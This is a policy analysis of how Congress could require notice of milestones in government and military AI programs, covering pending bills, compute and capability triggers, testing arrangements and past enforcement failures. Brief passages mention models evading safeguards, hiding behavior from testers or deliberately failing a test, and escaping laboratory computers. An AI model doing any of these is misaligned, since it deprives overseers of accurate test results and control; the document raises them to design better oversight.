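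Gillibrand's bill has two smaller drafting problems. The secretary's seven days run from receipt of a company's report "under subsection (b)", but companies report under subsection (c), and subsection (b) is about guidance. This is almost certainly a slip, and receiving a report would probably count as discovering the incident anyway. The second problem is a clause saying that nothing in the section requires disclosure "in a manner inconsistent with the protection of classified information". The sensible reading is that officials must send secret notices through secure channels, but an official who wanted to withhold a notice could read the clause more broadly. The Pentagon's 1999 duty to report security failures includes a clause that rules out this kind of argument, and adding it would strengthen the bill.

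The bill sets no penalty for a missing notice. It does not freeze any money, and a late notice would not stop a deployment.

### The contractor bill, the HALO Act and the Senate text

Gillibrand later joined Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, on a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. As Vincent describes it, the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

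The $100 million threshold is harder to manipulate than a list the secretary controls, although a company could try to split a large contract into smaller ones. The regular certification is also useful because having to sign one every 90 days would give an executive a reason to ask the company's engineers what had changed, and a false certificate would be easier to prove than a failure to notice an incident.

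The deadlines resemble those in Gillibrand's own bill, with 72 hours for incidents such as stolen weights and seven days for vulnerabilities and worrying behavior. But the seven days would start only when the company discovers that the issue is material, so it could first spend two months deciding whether a new hacking ability was material. The "reasonable person" test in S. 4656 avoids this problem. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so legislators would benefit most if the Pentagon also had a duty, like the one in S. 4656, to pass on the important ones.

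Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) relies on scheduled reports. Every six months, the Pentagon would have to send the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees its after-action reports on significant operational uses of AI, including an account of any critical incidents. Another six-monthly report would list each weapon in the field that could not be certified as meeting the bill's safety requirements. No event would require earlier notice, so the committees might not learn of a January incident until July.

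The HALO Act has a better list of recipients than Gillibrand's bill and something close to a sanction. Within about a year of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to review every AI-enabled weapon system the bill covers and attest in writing whether each one complied with the main requirements. It would have to stop using any system whose compliance it could not attest to. Failing to report on a weapon would therefore mean losing the use of it, much as a late report on a weapon's overrun triggers an automatic freeze on contracts. The bill weakens this rule by also asking for any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", which implies that some of these weapons would stay in service.

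Schiff's bill would do little about a model that learned to break into networks, because it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from its design rules, advance reviews and list of prohibited uses. An after-action report could still cover a significant operational use of such a model, but it would not cover an ability that had not been used.

The HALO Act would improve on Gillibrand's rule about categories by requiring a fresh review when a new version of an approved weapon differs materially from the original in its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures. Officials could not avoid this review by calling a much more capable system a software update. The Pentagon would conduct the review internally, but Congress could use the same test to decide when it should receive another notice.

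The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its version of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely followed a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would write the review process for autonomous weapons into law and spell out what human judgment requires, such as ways for operators to supervise a system and shut it down. It would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, would still allow AI in nuclear targeting. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

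The Senate text would create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Committee staff could learn a great deal from these records, but only if they knew what to ask for, a problem Britain's intelligence committee also faces. The quality of the records would also depend on testing. The text assigns testing under realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. A smaller office would find fewer problems to report, even if everyone followed the rules.

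The House subcommittee that proposed the Pentagon's AI incident program also wanted to speed up adoption. Its draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The two aims are compatible if notices are short and most involve no waiting period.

### The final fiscal 2027 text

In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections in the fiscal 2027 act. It is unconfirmed which proposed AI rules survived in the text released on 8 December.

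The research title of the U.S. House of Representatives text has a few related sections, including one that creates a pilot program using automated tools to protect AI systems' data and another on a test and evaluation repository. That repository belongs to the Pentagon's center for test ranges and is separate from the Senate's proposed repository of incidents. No section heading in the research title refers to notifying Congress of an AI system's abilities or failures. Such a rule would fit more naturally in the title on cyberspace, where the fiscal 2026 act put most of its AI provisions. The new text also includes the annual intelligence authorization act as a separate division, where Congress could place a duty to notify the intelligence committees.

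### Requiring approval instead of notice

S. 4656 would go further than notice for some weapons by forbidding the executive to field them until Congress agrees. The bill would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, such as human-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attacks. The Pentagon would have to send the defense committees a written certification 30 days before fielding an excepted system. It could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, which, like a bill, must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature.

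The Pentagon's request would have to explain why a system under closer human control could not do the job, and include a legal opinion and a plan for preventing unintended escalation. A committee that did not act within 20 days of a resolution's introduction would lose control of it. The Senate could then debate it for no more than ten hours and could not amend it. The House would have no equivalent guarantee of a vote. Approval would expire after three years. To renew it, the Pentagon would have to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

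The case for requiring approval is that notice can inform legislators of a program without giving them the power to stop it. The Gang of Eight, for example, can learn of a covert action that all its members oppose and have no direct way to block it. If Congress does nothing after a notice, the program goes ahead, but if it does nothing after a request for approval, the weapon stays out of service. Officials also have a strong reason to disclose what they are doing, since they cannot lawfully proceed without asking. A presidential finding works similarly, except that the approval comes from within the executive branch.

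Approval is much harder to reconcile with secrecy than notice is. A notice can go to a few dozen cleared members and aides, while a resolution needs a vote of both chambers. The bill puts the details in a classified annex to limit this problem, but one provision requires the resolution to name the weapon and its mission, while another prescribes a text that identifies the weapon only by the date of the Pentagon's request. Naming the weapon could reveal it to foreign governments, but without the name, most members would be voting on something they had not studied.

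The constitutional objections to an approval rule are also stronger than those to a notice rule. In 1988 the Senate Intelligence Committee argued that the president would remain free to act under a notice rule, but supporters of an approval rule cannot make that argument. They can argue instead that Congress has the power to decide which weapons to pay for, and that a joint resolution avoids the Supreme Court's 1983 objection to legislative vetoes because it is itself a law. A president might accept these arguments for a weapon still in development but reject them for one that commanders wanted to use in a war.

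Approval also requires someone to know in advance what to ask for, as with a planned weapon. If a model unexpectedly learned to break into networks during training, it would have that ability before Congress could vote on it. Congress could still require approval for the next step, such as connecting the model to a live network, but it would first need a notice that the model had the ability.

For most state AI programs, requiring notice is more practical than requiring approval, which is best kept for a few planned uses that would be hard to reverse. Gillibrand's bill roughly follows this division for weapons, but it does not require approval to train a frontier model or to use one inside a government laboratory. If Congress wanted a say in those steps, it could start by requiring notice of the signed authorization for each large training run, and add an approval vote later if the notices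 showed a need for one.

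## Which AI milestones could trigger notice, and how they would be measured

A rule requiring notice of each large training run has to define "large". The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A statute could also require notice based on what a model can do, where officials use it, or what they let it do without approval. The table gives invented wording for each of these triggers, and for a regular report as a backstop.

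| Kind of trigger | When notice would be due |
|---|---|
| Resources | At least 15 days before a training run that will bring a model's total compute to 10^26 operations, and before each fourfold increase after that |
| Capability | Within 7 days of a test or other evidence showing that a model can take control of a protected test network without human help |
| Deployment | At least 15 days before staff first use a model for anything except testing it, or connect it to a weapon, a surveillance system or a live network |
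| Authority | Within 7 days of a decision to let a model take a listed action without a person's approval |
| Calendar | Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, even if no other notice was due |

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends a similar scheme for a project in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever effective compute, a measure that accounts for better training methods, had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. She combines these triggers because a model can become dangerous before its training ends and new abilities can appear suddenly, surprising even the developers. The reports would go to the project's board, executive branch officials, auditors and risk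 team. A statute could use the same triggers but would have to add legislators to the recipients.

### Counting operations and dollars

Several AI rules already use a threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations for training a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about plans to train models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois use the same figure to define frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

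A government program could reach this level with computers it already plans to build. If each processor did 10^15 useful operations a second, one of the 10,000-processor clusters planned for the Genesis Mission would take about 116 days to reach it. The 100,000-processor cluster planned for Argonne would take less than 12. After the first notice, the fourfold rule would require more notices at 4 × 10^26, 1.6 × 10^27, 6.4 × 10^27 and so on. If the program's training runs grew 1,024-fold from the first threshold, it would send six notices in all.

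Compute is a good trigger for early notice because officials have to reserve the processors before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Auditors can later check the total compute used from the number of processors and the hours they ran. But this total is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. A huge but harmless weather model could require notice, while a smaller model trained mainly for hacking could stay below the threshold. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that running a finished model for longer can make it more capable without further training.

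The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier AI developers introduced in July, counts fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's compute total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. It does not mention the computing power an older model uses to write training material for a new one, so a developer could argue that this doesn't count. The July text also misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations, although the sponsors plainly meant 10^26.

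Spending is another measure of resources, and it can reveal a program that is still hiring staff and buying processors. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so escape the top category. He recommends that Congress require a developer to meet only one of the two thresholds.

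The revenue test makes little sense for a government laboratory, which is funded mostly by public money and may never sell its models. A statute on state AI programs should count only spending. Officials could still keep the figure low by spreading costs over several agencies' accounts or giving the program free time on a government supercomputer. The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending would help, since it applies regardless of how accountants classify the money and includes the cost of security and evaluation. Congress would need to add the value of computing time and combine the spending of every agency and contractor involved.

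### Why raw compute gives late notice

Counting operations becomes less useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the operations used by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26.

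The next table uses the lowest of those estimates to show an imaginary laboratory that trains one large model a year. Notice is due at 10^26 and at each fourfold increase.

| Year | Operations used | Efficiency compared with 2027 | Effective compute | Notice if the law counts operations | Notice if the law counts effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
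| 2028 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 | 6 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 | 2.7 × 10^27 | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 4 × 10^26 | 27 | 1.08 × 10^28 | Yes | Yes |

If the duty to notify depended only on the number of operations, Congress would receive no notice between 2027 and 2030. By 2030 the laboratory's model would have 108 times the effective compute of the model in the first notice. A newer program might never have to give notice, because by 2029 it could match the 2027 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

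Nobody can measure the gain in efficiency as precisely as the number of operations. A 2028 run of 10^26 operations would count as 3 × 10^26 on the lowest estimate, which would require no new notice, and as 6 × 10^27 on the highest, which would cross two more thresholds. Officials who wanted to avoid notice would choose the low estimate. Congress could have a body outside the program publish an estimate of the gain each year, and require notice whenever either raw or effective compute crossed a threshold. The reference date would also have to stay fixed, or officials could restart the count, as the Pentagon does when it resets a weapon's baseline.

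Hastings-Woodhouse prefers effective compute despite these difficulties and wants the project to review its thresholds regularly. She reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a program's effective compute grew tenfold a year, these rules would require tests about every 16 weeks, 7 months and 9 months, respectively. Even the strictest rule would produce only three or four notices a year, which a committee could easily handle.

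The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. King argues that Congress should allow changes in both directions, since training runs may not keep growing. He would also count a model as frontier AI if it scored high enough on an approved test, however little compute its developer had used.

### Measuring what a model can do

A capability trigger comes closest to what legislators would want to know, but it relies on a test whose result depends heavily on how staff run it. A model that can't break into a network in ten minutes might succeed with a day, standard hacking tools and a hundred attempts. Officials who wanted to avoid notice could limit the test to ten minutes. The statute should require test conditions at least as favorable to the model as those in which anyone plans to use it.

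Existing rules offer little wording to copy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Biden's order never required companies to perform a particular test or report a particular ability. When she surveyed company safety frameworks in 2025, only xAI's named the tests it would use, but it did not give the scores that would require action. In June, Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that there were still no agreed methods for measuring even hacking ability or help with weapons. S. 4656, Senator Gillibrand's bill, refers to "materially increased" abilities, a phrase that does not specify how to measure the increase.

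Hacking is probably the easiest dangerous ability to test, since testers can check whether the model controls the test network at the end. For biological and chemical weapons, testers often look for uplift, meaning how much better people perform with the model's help than without it. Suppose 8 of 40 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, and 14 of another 40 do so with the model. The model may have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. A laboratory could call the result inconclusive and spend months on a larger trial. To keep this from delaying notice, the statute could require notice of any result that suggests uplift, even if it doesn't prove it.

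AI that automates AI research is even harder to measure. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan want the government to monitor frontier systems for this capability, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office. But Khan writes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

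A laboratory could estimate how much of its research AI leads, but reasonable people could disagree about what counts as leading. If a statute required notice at 25 percent, and one rater put the share at 24 percent and another at 27, the laboratory could avoid the duty by choosing the lower estimate. Both raters would agree that the share had passed 10 percent, so several low thresholds would be more useful than one high threshold.

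A single number for general ability would avoid some of these judgments. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The measure is attractive for a statute because it takes little computation and requires no human graders.

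But perplexity could miss the changes that matter most to legislators. Developers also train models by rewarding successful results, a method called reinforcement learning, which could make a model much better at hacking without changing how well it predicts text. Effective compute partly shares this weakness, because researchers often estimate efficiency gains from how well models predict text. Either measure could supplement a list of specific abilities but should not replace it.

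According to Khan, loss of control also lacks an accepted measure. Testing for it is difficult too, because a model might hide the behavior testers are looking for, so a reassuring result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test. A trigger that depends on finding bad intentions in a model would therefore be unreliable. The problem matters less for a hacking test, although a model could deliberately fail one too.

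### Reporting below the level of danger

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that staff should have to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to halt the project. She wants a "significant buffer" between the two levels, and very cautious reporting thresholds until the science of testing improves. Part of the reason is that a report made at the danger level leaves little time to prepare. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. That is much too high a threshold for notifying a committee about a model, though it may be suitable for deciding to shut the model down.

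A buffer also protects against errors in testing. Experts might consider a model dangerous once it can break into half of all well-protected networks, and testers might try it on ten unrelated ones. A model with exactly that ability would break into fewer than five about 38 percent of the time by chance, so Congress would often not be notified if notice required five successes. Requiring only two would reduce the chance of missing the model to about 1 percent, but it would also lead to some unnecessary notices. A model that could break into only a tenth of networks would still reach two successes about 26 percent of the time.

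These extra notices would be tolerable if they were short and required no pause in the work. For unexpected abilities, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar channel for AI could send the same message to a committee's cleared staff, so legislators would not have to wait for each layer of management to forward it.

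### First use, and connection to other systems

Deployment is easier to date than ability because someone has to create user accounts or connect one system to another. A deployment trigger also covers a mediocre model in a sensitive job, such as choosing people for surveillance. Such a model might show no dangerous ability on any test and use little compute, but legislators would have good reason to hear about it. However, the trigger would miss a powerful model that was stolen before deployment or escaped from the laboratory's computers during training.

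The definition of deployment has to include use by the developer itself. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. If a statute on state AI programs copied that wording, an agency could train a model and give it to thousands of its own analysts without deploying it under the statute. By contrast, in a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models at both points, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

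Officials could also describe ordinary use as testing. If 200 engineers use a new model to write software for three months, their managers can truthfully say they are learning how well it works. Congress could prevent this by counting any use by more than 25 people, or for more than 14 days, as deployment, whatever its purpose. A separate rule should cover connecting a model to a weapon, a surveillance database or a live network, because one engineer could do that in an afternoon without exceeding either limit.

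### Permission to act alone

An agency can make a model much more dangerous without improving it or giving it to more people. For example, it might let the model start experiments that a person previously had to approve. Only an authority trigger, which is based on what the model is allowed to do, would require notice of that change. The statute could list the actions covered by this trigger, such as attacking a network, starting a training run, copying a model's weights, changing the model's own safeguards and using force.

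The office of Sen. Schiff describes a defense bill that would use this approach to ban removing a human from the chain of decisions for "initiating or terminating nuclear weapons employment". The wording is useful because it names a particular decision, so an inspector can ask who makes it and look for an order that changed who does. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further than notice by giving a government project's board power over any expansion of a system's permissions.

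The trigger would miss cases in which people keep the formal power to approve but stop using it. An employee who has to approve 500 requests an hour has about seven seconds for each. An official could also approve a general plan once and let the model carry out a thousand actions under it. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require "meaningful human oversight", which would also need a measure. One option is to have agencies record how long reviewers spend on each request and how many they refuse, and to treat approval of a plan as covering only the actions it describes individually.

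### A report every quarter

Regular reports would cover slow changes that cross no threshold, and abilities that nobody thought to put on the list. They would also help legislators tell whether a lack of notices meant that no milestone had been reached or that an official had failed to report one. Every quarter, the law could require an official to identify the program's most capable model, give the test results and total compute, list the model's permissions, and certify that no other notice was overdue, much as contractors would under the Gillibrand and Banks bill.

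A fixed reporting schedule is too slow to be the main trigger. If reports are due 15 days after each quarter, Congress might not hear about a discovery made on 1 January until 15 April. Officials can also meet each deadline by repeating vague paragraphs, so the statute should require figures that readers can compare with the previous report. For example, a table of scores on the same tests in every report would show a sudden rise even if officials described it as routine progress.

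### Do the bills on AI companies cover government laboratories?

Three bills before Congress would regulate frontier AI developers, but none seems designed for a government AI program. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which describes a company much better than an agency. The bill covers only models "made available or used" in such commerce, so a secret model that never left the government might not be covered. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

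Contractors, which run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, may be an exception. A lawyer could argue that a contractor that trains a large model at one of these laboratories is a frontier developer. But under the bill, the contractor's incident reports would go to the Commerce Department, not to Congress. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it is unconfirmed whether the definitions changed.

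The other two bills also focus on companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as imposing duties on "frontier labs", and Jacobs argues for it on the grounds that companies should not police themselves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model is released, but that requirement would not affect a classified model that the government kept for itself. Congress could remove the doubt in any of these bills by stating that "developer" includes federal agencies and anyone who trains a model for them, though it would still need to add a duty to inform legislators.

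### Who runs the tests, and what happens if nobody does

A program's own staff know its models best and can test them every day, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. For companies, the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use licensed private testers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Khan points out that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. She also notes that the government lacks the necessary access to models, methods and expert staff.

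When the government is the developer, access to the model is no longer an obstacle, but a government tester and the program would both answer to the president. Private testers would need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can revoke. A reasonable compromise would be to have the program run the routine tests and an agency outside its chain of command confirm the important ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could do this for a program at the Pentagon or the Energy Department. Cleared staff from the Government Accountability Office could then repeat a few tests each year for Congress.

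Testers should also have to correct their earlier findings. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, could require licensed testers to file a supplementary report when an unexpected ability cast doubt on an earlier finding. A similar rule for state AI programs would cover a model that passed its test in March but that users found to have an unexpected ability in May.

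None of this helps if the agency never orders a test, so the statute could require one at each compute threshold and again before first use. An agency might still miss the deadline because its testers were busy or it expected an unwelcome result. Khan found that OpenAI's proposal for federal law would let a company release its model if the government's evaluation was late. A notice law should instead presume that the model has the ability if no valid result exists 30 days after a test was due, and require the agency to notify Congress.

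This presumption would impose only a light burden because the program could continue. An official would only have to report that the model had crossed a compute threshold and that nobody had tested its hacking ability, and could withdraw the notice if a test showed that the model lacked that ability. Officials could not avoid giving notice by leaving a model untested, and the committee would learn which programs needed more testers.

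## Enforcement: the Bergdahl transfer and what followed when notice was not given

A precise notification trigger does little good if an agency can ignore it without consequence. In 2014 the Pentagon failed to give Congress the required 30 days' notice before the Bergdahl transfer, even though Congress had banned spending on such transfers without notice. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was penalized.

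### The exchange for Sergeant Bergdahl

On 31 May 2014 the Taliban released Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier they had held since 2009, and in exchange the Pentagon transferred five detainees from the military prison at Guantanamo Bay to Qatar. Section 1035 of that year's defense act allowed such transfers if the defense secretary made certain determinations about security. The secretary also had to give eight congressional committees notice, with detailed reasons, at least 30 days beforehand, which in this case meant by 1 May. The Pentagon's letters were dated 31 May. Committee leaders heard by telephone that weekend and received the letters on 2 June.

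Congress had also made notice a condition of spending. Section 8111 of the defense appropriations act barred the Pentagon from using the act's funds for a transfer "except in accordance with section 1035". Nine Republican senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the Pentagon had complied. Ten weeks later, GAO's *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) concluded that the Pentagon had not complied and had unlawfully spent $988,400 from an Army account. The spending also broke the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided, because Congress had provided no money for a transfer without notice.

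The Pentagon argued that a transfer was lawful once the secretary had made the required determinations, even if no one had notified Congress. GAO replied that section 8111 referred to the whole of section 1035, and that the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon's argument would have been stronger without section 8111, because section 1035 had no provision making a transfer unlawful for lack of notice.

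The administration also argued, much as the Justice Department had for Reagan, that waiting would have unconstitutionally interfered with the president's duty to protect service members and other Americans abroad. President Obama had warned when he signed the defense act that section 1035 could sometimes violate the separation of powers. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional question, which it considered a matter for others. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said the administration had previously briefed Congress about a possible exchange, according to UPI (2014). But such a briefing does not give members a date or the final terms. Urgency might have justified a shorter wait, but it does not explain why the committees heard nothing until the day of the transfer.

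GAO told the Pentagon to report its violation to the president and Congress but could not punish anyone. The Antideficiency Act allows agencies to discipline officials who break it, and the Justice Department can prosecute those who do so knowingly and willfully. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody. It had already agreed that the recovery of Bergdahl was lawful, according to a Pentagon spokesman quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*.

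### The dismissed inspectors general

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside federal agencies. The law required him to notify Congress 30 days in advance and give a "substantive rationale" for each dismissal. TribLive reported that each instead received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. Government lawyers argued that the president could remove them without showing cause or waiting 30 days.

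In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She still refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. CBS News explained that if they returned, Trump could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm".

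The court measured the harm to the inspectors general, who had brought the case. Congress, however, had lost a month in which members could have questioned the reasons for the dismissals or pressed Trump to change his mind. If a court treats a missed notice as no worse than a short delay, a president has little reason to give notice. The dismissals also matter for other notification duties, because inspectors general often discover missed deadlines, as one did at the FDIC.

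### The hold on Hegseth's travel money

Congress tried withholding funds in the fiscal 2026 defense act, which let the defense secretary's office spend "not more than 75 percent" of its travel money until Pete Hegseth gave the armed services committees unedited video of military strikes on alleged drug boats. It also demanded copies of the orders behind the strikes and compliance with rules on keeping the committees informed, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025).

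The administration had already given at least 13 briefings on the strikes, but Adam Smith, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials "did not inform us of these strikes". Some Republicans supported the hold too. Representative Don Bacon told The Hill, in a report NewsNation carried as *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*, that it was time to show Hegseth that Congress was "an independent branch".

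While the measure was still a bill, PBS reported that Hegseth had promised to give the committees the video by the next day. Stassis (2026) reports in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* that he showed members of the two committees footage of the most disputed attack, from September 2025, but refused to release it publicly. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking for unedited video of the strikes, which by then numbered at least 64. The hold did not get senators everything they wanted. It may have helped members see one video, though publicity might have achieved the same result.

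The hold was also mild. If the office had spread its travel evenly over the fiscal year, which began in October 2025, it would not have reached the 75 percent limit until the end of June, three months before the fiscal year and the hold were both due to end.

The committee's next version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), was much tougher. It would let the office spend only 25 percent of its fiscal 2027 travel money, enough for about three months, before it delivered seven items. They include the Pentagon's procedures for notifying Congress of sensitive activities and its investigation of the February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's comptroller would have to report the office's travel spending every 30 days so the committees could check whether it was staying within the limit.

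The Pentagon had probably finished the school investigation in May, but Congress had not received it by June, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Senators from both parties wrote the limit on Hegseth's travel funds into the bill to force the Pentagon to release the investigation. It is unconfirmed whether the defense bill released on 8 December kept the tougher hold.

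Congress also restricts travel money to enforce routine demands. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Joint Energetics Transition Office Delay Cited In Travel Funds Hold* describes a limit on several officials' travel until the Pentagon set up an office required by a law passed two years earlier. Such limits are easy to vote for because they annoy senior officials without taking equipment from troops. But a secretary determined to keep a secret can tolerate traveling less.

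A president may also claim that a funding hold does not fully bind the executive. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) said he would interpret two other holds in the act so that they did not impair his ability to manage the executive branch. He also objected to section 1622, which requires information about national security programs and operations that "become compromised or fail", and said he would follow it only as far as his constitutional authority over secrets allowed. A president could raise the same objection to a duty to report AI incidents. The statement's lists of objections do not include section 1061, on waivers for autonomous weapons, but they are not exhaustive.

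### Breaches that nobody in Congress notices

In all of these disputes, Congress learned of the event quickly. Bergdahl's release was world news, the inspectors general knew they had lost their jobs, and the Pentagon posted clips of the boat strikes on social media. A less public breach can stay hidden for years. In October 2024 the Labor Department reported that it had spent $498,095 in September 2017 without giving Congress the required advance notice, according to GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports*.

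Suppose a test in March shows that a model in a secret government laboratory can break into protected networks. The law requires notice to Congress within seven days, but the laboratory sends none. No outsider has seen the test, and the work continues. How much could each of Congress's tools do to enforce the law?

Conditions on funds can work even if Congress doesn't know about a breach, because the federal officials who certify payments can be personally liable for illegal ones. If the law required notice before a large training run, a finance officer who found no notice on file could refuse to pay for it. Section 3094 of title 50, which governs intelligence spending, already contains such conditions. An intelligence agency may generally spend money on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized the money for it. To use money authorized for something else, the agency must first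 notify the committees and show that the new activity is a higher priority. Similar spending bars apply to covert actions and new controlled access programs.

These conditions would not cover the March test. If Congress had authorized the money for AI research, the laboratory could keep spending it for that purpose. Congress could instead bar spending on any further training or use of the model until the notice went out. That condition would be stronger, but the finance officer would have to know the test result, and the laboratory's managers might not pass it on.

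Fencing is even less suited to an event members don't know about, since they have to specify what they are waiting for. They could instead tie the money to a document due on a fixed date, whether or not anything had happened.

The law could require the head of the program to certify personally in each quarterly report that no notice is overdue. Congress would see at once if the certificate was missing, even if it knew nothing about the model. A program head who had failed to give notice of a test would have to disclose it, refuse to sign, or sign a false statement, which can be a crime. The Justice Department might decline to prosecute a colleague, but the usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions leaves time for a later administration to reconsider.

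The obvious way for the program head to evade the requirement is to avoid learning about the test, so the statute should also require certificates from the laboratory's director and the head of testing. It should say exactly what they are certifying. The U.S. Senate bill's section on generals and admirals who leave their posts early is a useful model. It would require the defense secretary to sign a statement of the reasons and certify whether the removal was principally retaliation for honest advice. That question is much harder to answer vaguely than a request for "relevant information".

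Auditors can discover a breach if they examine the underlying records as well as the notices. GAO needed a request from senators in the Bergdahl case, but Congress could order it to compare a program's test results with its notices every year. GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head the way Trump dismissed the inspectors general. GAO's ordinary power to sue for records does not cover activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, so the statute would have to guarantee it access to the laboratory's logs.

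Auditors could still miss the March test if they relied on sampling. A random sample of 20 of the laboratory's 200 test records would have only a 10 percent chance of including it. Auditors would do better to examine every test that measured an ability named in the statute, though no audit would find a result that staff had never recorded.

Protected disclosure is the best tool when managers are deliberately hiding an event, because it relies on someone who already knows about it. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees, which includes willfully withholding important facts about an intelligence activity from Congress. The employee first goes to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess the complaint. The agency head then has seven days to forward it.

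This route nearly failed in 2019, when an employee complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress learned of it only because the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees, which received the complaint about two weeks later. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. He gave Congress 30 days' notice but put Atkinson on leave immediately, so members had no time to intervene before he stopped working.

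Congress could let employees and contractors in AI programs go straight to a committee's cleared staff, much as German intelligence employees can approach the Bundestag's panel. Secrecy would still limit this channel. If only six people knew about the March test, managers could probably guess which of them had talked, and legal protection against retaliation might not reassure the other five.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

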